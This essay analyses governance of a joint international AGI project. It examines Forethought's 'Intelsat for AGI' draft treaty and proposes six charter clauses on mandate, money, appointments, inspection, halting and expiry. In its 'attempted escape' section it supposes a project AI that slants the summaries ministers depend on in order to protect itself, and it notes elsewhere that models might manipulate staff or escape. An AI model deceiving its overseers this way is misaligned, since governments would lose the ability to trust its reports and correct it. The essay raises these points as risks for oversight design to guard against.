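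Independence based on a company's own rules is weak because the company can usually repeal them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but within days he had returned and most of the board had left. Caputo himself thinks outside regulation would still be necessary. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee, but Rosenbacke and colleagues object that no company has said who outside it could stop anything. Legal power is not enough either. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

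Supporters of tight government control can answer that a halt may decide a contest between states, and that elected governments at least have a claim to make such choices. A board may know nothing about a dictatorship's plans, and if it stops the project by mistake and the dictatorship takes the lead, voters cannot dismiss the board. Anyone who wanted to control the most powerful technology in the world would also be tempted to target the experts who held a veto over it.

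Several governments may also be safer than one. MacAskill and Hadshar suppose that any democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of authoritarian impulses. If four leaders would all have to agree before the project could become autocratic, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. But that figure is right only if the leaders' impulses are independent. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a war or panic that gave all four such impulses, the total risk would be just over 5 per cent, about thirty times higher.

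Government control is also dangerous, because AI could remove limits on governments. Alan Rozenshtein, interviewed by Executive Functions, argues that AI available within three to five years could massively increase a president's control over the executive branch. According to a lecture published by LawAI, this would fit comfortably within current constitutional doctrine. The order of June 2026 illustrates a milder danger of government control. There may have been a good reason for the order, but other governments could not have known whether there was.

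A third view is that governments should not create a single project, because any charter might fail. This argument is strong because a joint project with a monopoly on advanced AI would be as hard to replace from its first day as Moses and Hoover seemed to the politicians who relied on them. One reader, commenting on MacAskill and Hadshar's essay, argues for moving as far as possible from a single point of failure and preparing especially for failures that happen together. With several developers, a government that distrusts one can use another, and outside experts have somewhere to work.

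But several developers also race each other, which is the problem shown in the table of halts. Forethought favours a monopoly because even a pause of a few months at the right moment could be hugely valuable, and only a developer with a secure lead can easily pause. It tentatively prefers a joint project, but admits that centralising development also risks abuse of power and less innovation.

Two intermediate options would leave several developers in place. Wilf-Townsend favours private auditors under government oversight. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory body that all AI companies would have to join and fund, with a public agency able to direct or veto its actions. Both options would give up the secure lead, but a failure in their rules would be less likely to affect all AI development at once. They seem a better starting point unless racing becomes so dangerous that only a monopoly can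 slow it.

### A division of decisions

If governments do create a joint project, the conditions support independence for a narrow set of tasks:

| Decision | Independent experts | Elected governments |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Choose and run the tests, and report to every member | Set the level of risk they will accept |
| Halting a run | Halt at once if a system crosses the limit | May overrule the halt, openly and jointly |
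| Release | May refuse safety clearance | Decide whether and to whom to release |
| Model's values | Test whether the model follows the rules | Choose the rules |
| Profits and access | A separate trustee pays the agreed shares | Set the shares |
| Military use | Report on safety | Decide jointly what to allow |

This is close to Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, but she admits that there is no clear line between technical safety and strategy. Fear of a rival may affect how much risk a board accepts, even if nobody intends it. The level of risk is also hard to measure, so experts who interpret the limit will make some policy themselves. One of Tucker's precepts, reprinted by Money and Banking, would let an agency ask politicians for special approval when setting aside a measurable standard requires a political judgement. This would return the hardest cases to governments, but a board that often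 asked for approval would be little more than an adviser.

Letting governments overrule a safety board's decision to halt weakens the promise that the board exists to protect. Investors respond within minutes when a finance minister publicly overrules a central bank, but outsiders wouldn't know to respond if governments overruled a safety board in secret. Requiring several governments to agree makes overruling the board less likely, though they might still agree if they all fear the same rival.

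American law is another obstacle. Wilf-Townsend argues that an independent federal agency for AI is ruled out, because the Supreme Court's decision on the Federal Trade Commission would let a president dismiss its heads. A board created by treaty might fall outside that decision, but it would still need access to computers in the United States.

A legal power to halt may also fail in practice. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, classified by two language models, and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of them. Where someone could have stopped an AI agent but did not, the missing element was mostly technical capacity, not legal authority. Only seven of the forty AI laws and other governance documents he reviewed contained binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully explained when it could restart. Independent experts would therefore need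 control of the equipment as well as the right to give orders.

Even safety testing meets several of Tucker's conditions only in part. According to a review of his book in *The American Interest*, Tucker admits that legislators almost never honour the requirement of a clear goal, and he does not demand perfect compliance before any delegation. It seems reasonable to make safety testing independent anyway, because otherwise worried governments would judge their own tests. But the case is too weak to justify permanent independence. The board's powers should lapse after a few years unless governments renew them, even though the board may court politicians as the date approaches, as the Second Bank of the United States did.

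## Clauses for the charter of a joint AI project

A safety board with narrow powers and an expiry date needs a founding text that sets both. The fullest attempt at such a text for a joint AI project is the plain-English draft treaty that Forethought attached to its January 2026 proposal. The treaty would create an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI". Forethought expects many of the draft's specifics to be wrong, but it gives figures, so readers can work out which governments could outvote the others.

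### The satellite organisation behind the draft

Intelsat began in 1964 under an interim agreement between the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members supplied capital, paid to use the satellites and received a return on their investment. The United States had the technology to build the network alone, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). But sharing the system with allies helped it more in its competition with the Soviet Union for the goodwill of developing countries. By 1969 the satellites covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

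Each member's share of the votes depended on its use of the system. The United States started with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5 per cent, so nothing could pass without it. But fourteen kinds of important decision also required 12.5 per cent of the votes to come from other members. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, this fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so if they sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it.

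The Europeans accepted these terms because they were temporary. Everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position in negotiating a permanent agreement. That agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took the management of the system away from COMSAT, the American company that had run it from the start. With AI, the American lead may grow instead. Forethought accepts that the United States might then be less willing to promise a smaller share later. The United States would also have less reason to keep the promise.

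### Who could decide alone

Forethought's draft ties votes to shares in the project. The United States holds 52 per cent. The eight other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent goes to all countries in good standing, which must not train very large models without permission or attack members. Later members can buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Companies can buy it too, but only countries get votes.

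Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can take them alone. Nine kinds of major decision need two-thirds of the vote, including when to release a model, what limits to put on its values, whether a country is in good standing and whether to amend the treaty itself. If all the equity counts, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points, nearly everything the other founders own. That is about 31 per cent of the non-American votes, almost exactly the proportion that Intelsat's 12.5 per cent rule required.

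The draft does not specify whether non-voting equity counts towards the total. If it does not, and companies buy the whole 23 per cent, the total is 77 points and the American share is 52 / 77, or 67.5 per cent. This is just over two-thirds, so the United States could take every major decision alone.

| Equity that counts | Total points | American share | Points the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
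| All of it | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| All except the reserved 10 | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except the 23 for later buyers | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| The founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The project could even start in this position. The 23 per cent goes on sale in stages, so if unsold equity carries no votes, the votes on the first day total at most 77. The reserved 10 per cent might not carry votes either, because countries that hold only reserved equity have invested nothing, and only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment can sit on the board of governors. If the reserved equity has no votes, companies need to buy only 12 of the 23 points to give the United States two-thirds of the votes.

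The main text of Forethought's proposal would prevent this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree to any major decision, so the United States would have to persuade five of the other eight. The treaty text in the appendix omits this rule, probably by accident, since the appendix is meant to give the same proposal in more detail. The omission matters because amending the treaty is a major decision, and a government that could amend the treaty alone could remove any other limit in it.

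Forethought's draft is weaker on money than on voting on major decisions. The United States' allies in Intelsat had a say over budgets, but the draft's list of major decisions doesn't include the budget. The draft gives members a share of the profit in proportion to their investment, but it doesn't limit how much the project may keep and reinvest, so the United States could decide that by simple majority. It also has no rules on audits, how long the people in charge may serve or who can dismiss them.

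Hastings-Woodhouse covers audit and the choice of experts in detail, but for a project under the US government alone, and she excludes the danger of concentrated power from her paper. Six short clauses could fill most of the gaps. In these clauses, "the council" means the member governments, and "the safety board" means the group of independent experts. Where a clause requires the founders' consent, each founding member has one vote.

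### Mandate

> The project may train AI systems, test them, and supply them to users the council approves. It may do nothing else. Safety takes priority over speed. Every year the council publishes the level of risk it will accept. A new activity needs the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, and it ends after two years unless they consent again.

The clause's closed list is modeled on laws that list the transactions central banks may make, its ranking of goals on the European Central Bank's treaty, and its yearly figure on Britain's inflation target. The clause is meant to prevent the kind of growth that turned an authority for one bridge into a regional builder.

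The aim Forethought states is to develop advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity" while preventing destructive or destabilising uses. That aim would let an organisation do almost anything useful, because Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The clause therefore lets the project supply its systems to hospitals but not run them.

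Supplying an institution is hard to separate from running it. If the project's agents order a hospital's drugs, keep its accounts and plan its shifts, the hospital's managers may have little left to decide. The published level of risk is also a much rougher guide than an inflation target.

### Money

> The council approves the project's spending for three years at a time, with the consent of two-thirds of the founding members. Computing time that the project uses itself counts as spending, at the price customers pay. The project may keep a reserve worth six months' costs. It pays the rest of its surplus to members and outside countries in fixed shares. It may not borrow. An outside auditor decides what counts as a cost.

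This clause combines the Federal Reserve's remittance with a ban on borrowing. It is meant to stop the project from building on its surplus as Triborough did. The sentence about computing time deals with a problem neither body had. Suppose the project earns $50 billion a year from customers and spends $30 billion. An ordinary remittance rule would take the remaining $20 billion. But the project could instead withhold $20 billion worth of computing time from its customers and use it to start a new line of work, and its accounts would then show no surplus. Moses could not have done this because he had to pay his builders, whereas an AI project can supply much of the labour itself.

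Counting computing time at the price customers pay helps only if that price is realistic. A project with a monopoly sets its own prices, so the auditor would have to judge what they should be.

In the early years, member governments that disliked the project's direction could also refuse to buy more equity. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and it proposes that the project sell equity in stages to pay for successive runs. Members would lose this check once revenue from customers could pay for the next run, so the clause matters most if the project succeeds.

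### Appointments

> Nine governments each nominate one member of the safety board from a list that the member countries' academies of science draw up. Board members serve a single six-year term, and three terms end every two years. Only a panel of judges from three member countries may remove them, after a hearing, for serious misconduct or incapacity. The project's director serves a single five-year term and holds no other office. A majority of the founding members may dismiss the director at any time.

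The clause protects the experts from dismissal but lets the founders vote to remove the director. The experts have to give governments bad news, and a government should not be able to dismiss them for it. The director runs a powerful organisation and could escape control, as J. Edgar Hoover did at the FBI. Each founder has one vote, so the United States cannot keep a director whom the others distrust or dismiss one by itself.

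Hastings-Woodhouse models her process for choosing experts on that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a US agency that oversees nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates. But American law would probably no longer protect such a board from the president, so the clause relies on judges from several countries, much as the euro area relies on the Court of Justice.

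The clause is weakest on the jobs board members hold before and after their term. Few people understand the dangers of advanced AI, and many of them already work for the companies that would build it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from independent research groups and government testing centres, but these are small. Someone who joins the board at 40 will need another job at 46, and the project would be an obvious employer. A long ban on working there would reduce the temptation to favour the project, but some of the best candidates might then refuse to serve.

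### Reporting

> The safety board chooses the inspectors, and a fixed share of members' contributions funds them. The inspectors have the same access to staff, models and computers as the project's own safety teams, and any employee may speak to them in private. They may not rely on the project's AI to judge the project. They send each report to every member government on the same day and in the same words, but they may keep dangerous technical details from the public. The project may add a reply to a report, but it may not edit or delay the report.

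AI companies began trying a voluntary version of this in 2026. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's. He cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei also thought evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports.

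Anthropic announced a much better arrangement ten days later. Six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, now have desks at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company cannot veto their findings. It can demand redactions in narrow categories, but METR can object in public without revealing what was redacted. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models stay off limits. Anthropic also requires that evaluators own no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Newer partners have weaker terms, and SecureBio, which studies biological threats, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

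OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised.

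In each case the company chooses who examines it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document that Trump and several AI companies signed in September, does not change this. It calls for each company to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common auditor appointed by the government. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) now includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A charter could go further by barring the project from choosing or paying its own inspectors.

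The clause is meant to keep overseers from ending up like Hoover's superiors, who knew only what the FBI told them. Because inspectors can also miss things, it protects conversations with employees too. Hastings-Woodhouse adds a procedure from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An employee who thinks a decision is unsafe can take it to a three-person panel, ideally from outside their chain of command, and appeal if the panel disagrees. In her version, a representative would argue the case so that the employee could stay anonymous.

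Sending every report to nine or more governments increases the risk of leaks. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR for a similar reason, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. The inspectors need to enter buildings in the host country, whose government could refuse them visas or security clearance without breaking the clause about editing reports.

### Override

> Any member of the technical staff may halt a training run for one hour. The safety board may extend the halt or refuse to clear a model for use. The council may overrule the board only with the consent of two-thirds of the founding members. It must put its order in writing and send it, with the board's objections, to every member's parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless the founding members consent again. The council may not use this power to publish a model's weights.

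Hastings-Woodhouse proposes the right of junior staff to stop a run, comparing it to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people, which limits the damage a malicious employee could do by halting runs. She would also keep the officer who carries out the halts away from the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people.

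The rest follows the British and Canadian rules for overruling a central bank. It should prevent a repeat of the Coyne affair, because governments that overrule the safety board would have to sign the decision.

A bad interest rate does little lasting harm if the central bank reverses it after 28 days. But a dangerous system could finish training or escape in that time, so the clause gives weaker protection here than in Britain. Most of the members' parliaments would also have to read the order in secret, so publicity would deter governments less.

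Hastings-Woodhouse would require the project's staff to present evidence of safety before and after the first stage of training, before any internal use, and before the model gets access to new systems or data. Each time, a supermajority of her proposed board would have to agree before the project could proceed. A divided board would therefore stop the project, whereas the clause above would let it continue. Her rule is safer, but she doubts that anyone can yet produce such evidence for models much more advanced than those of 2025. The board might therefore refuse often, and governments might get used to overruling it.

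### Expiry

> This charter ends five years after it takes effect unless the parliaments of two-thirds of the founding members renew it. If they do not, the project stops training new systems but may run its existing systems for one more year. The members' promise not to train such systems elsewhere lasts for two more years.

Forethought's draft, like Intelsat's first agreement, is temporary. Members must make permanent arrangements within five years of AGI's arrival or in 2045, whichever comes sooner.

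The draft would let an expert committee decide, if necessary, whether AGI has arrived, but it does not specify who appoints the committee. Appointing it isn't a major decision, so the United States could do so alone, and it would have a reason to prefer experts who think AGI is still some way off. The draft also does not specify what happens if the members miss the deadline. Intelsat's members began negotiating a permanent agreement in 1969, and it took effect four years later. If the old terms continue in the meantime, the country that benefits most from them can put off agreeing to new ones.

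A fixed expiry date is harder to dispute, and it prevents a temporary body from staying open indefinitely. The precedent is the First and Second Banks of the United States, which each had a 20-year charter. The power to train new systems has to expire at the same time as the safety board's powers, because otherwise the project could carry on with nobody to stop it.

Even so, the deadline lets a member government that thinks it would win a race threaten to let the charter expire unless the others accept worse terms. The extra two years without outside training reduce this danger, but only if the members keep their promise after the project has stopped.

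### An attempted escape

Suppose the founders adopt all six clauses and the project earns a surplus of $100 billion in its third year. The money clause stops the project from keeping the surplus, so it cannot build up an independent fortune. But the governments that oversee the project now depend on the payments, which makes them less willing to stop it. If the United States receives 52 per cent, or $52 billion a year, a three-month halt would cost it about $13 billion.

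The governments then ask the project to defend their power grids and banks against cyberattack, just as Roosevelt had asked Hoover for political intelligence. This is a new activity, so they have to vote on it, and they approve it because they asked for it. When they vote again two years later, their own agencies have let most of their defenders go, and nobody dares to end the arrangement. The mandate clause makes the expansion a deliberate choice but does not prevent it. The founders could require each country to keep enough staff to do the job without the project, but a finance minister would see those staff as waste until they were needed.

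The director becomes the only person who understands how all the parts of the project fit together. The appointments clause removes the director after five years at most, but it doesn't cover a company in the same position. Forethought proposes hiring one or more companies to develop the AI, as Intelsat hired COMSAT to manage its satellites. Replacing COMSAT took a new treaty and a transition that lasted until 1979. Intelsat's members could at least take over the management themselves, but a project with a monopoly would have few replacements for its contractor. The council would therefore probably have to pay for two contractors from the beginning.

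By the fourth year the inspectors are producing thousands of pages of reports. Ministers have no time to read them, so their officials ask the project's own AI for summaries. The reporting clause forbids the inspectors to rely on this AI but doesn't cover the ministers. Hastings-Woodhouse would let even her risk monitoring team use the project's models for forecasting, if the board approved, because AI may soon forecast better than people. The forecasts might well be more accurate on average, but a model that had learned to protect the project or itself could slant the few that mattered.

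Officials could check a random sample of summaries by hand. If they check one in twenty and the AI slants ten in a year, the chance that they check at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, and they would still have to recognise the slant. They could also use another developer's model to check, but if the project has a monopoly, any such model will be older and weaker. None of the six clauses really stops this step, and extending the ban to ministers would be almost impossible to enforce.

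### If the host government breaks the charter

In all these steps, the governments obey the charter. The hardest case to prevent is one in which the United States takes the project for itself. It would have half of the computers on its territory and probably most of the staff. Under Forethought's draft, enforcing the rules is a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes. The other members have at most 48 per cent, so they could never enforce the rules against the United States on their own. A charter should stop a member from voting on its own breach, but a vote alone would not give the other members physical access to data centres in the United States.

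Forethought's main text therefore adds physical safeguards, which the treaty text omits. The leaders of all founding members would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt each model's weights and give every founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

The switches conflict with Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal to cut the data centres off from outside networks to prevent theft. She points out that this rules out a remote switch, so even the president would have to send the order to an officer on the site. A foreign leader's order would go to the same officer, in a building that American police control. Encryption has a similar weakness. Computers normally have to decrypt the weights to run a model, so a government that controls the building might be able to copy them.

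The other founders would still have some power. Six of them could decrypt the weights without American consent and run the model on the half of the computers outside the United States. The prospect of two rival projects instead of an American monopoly might deter an American seizure. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could also stop supplying chips or the machines that make them. But a cutoff would affect the next data centre much more than the existing ones, so the threat is strongest before the project succeeds and may be nearly worthless afterwards. Forethought's study of Intelsat leaves open whether anyone could enforce the rules once a single member had a decisive advantage.

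The members could at least test the safeguards early. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the US State Department regularly rehearses its most urgent messages, aiming to deliver them in under ten minutes. Every few months, a different founder could order an American data centre to shut down while inspectors timed the response. If the host refused to take part, the others would find out while they could still withhold the chips.
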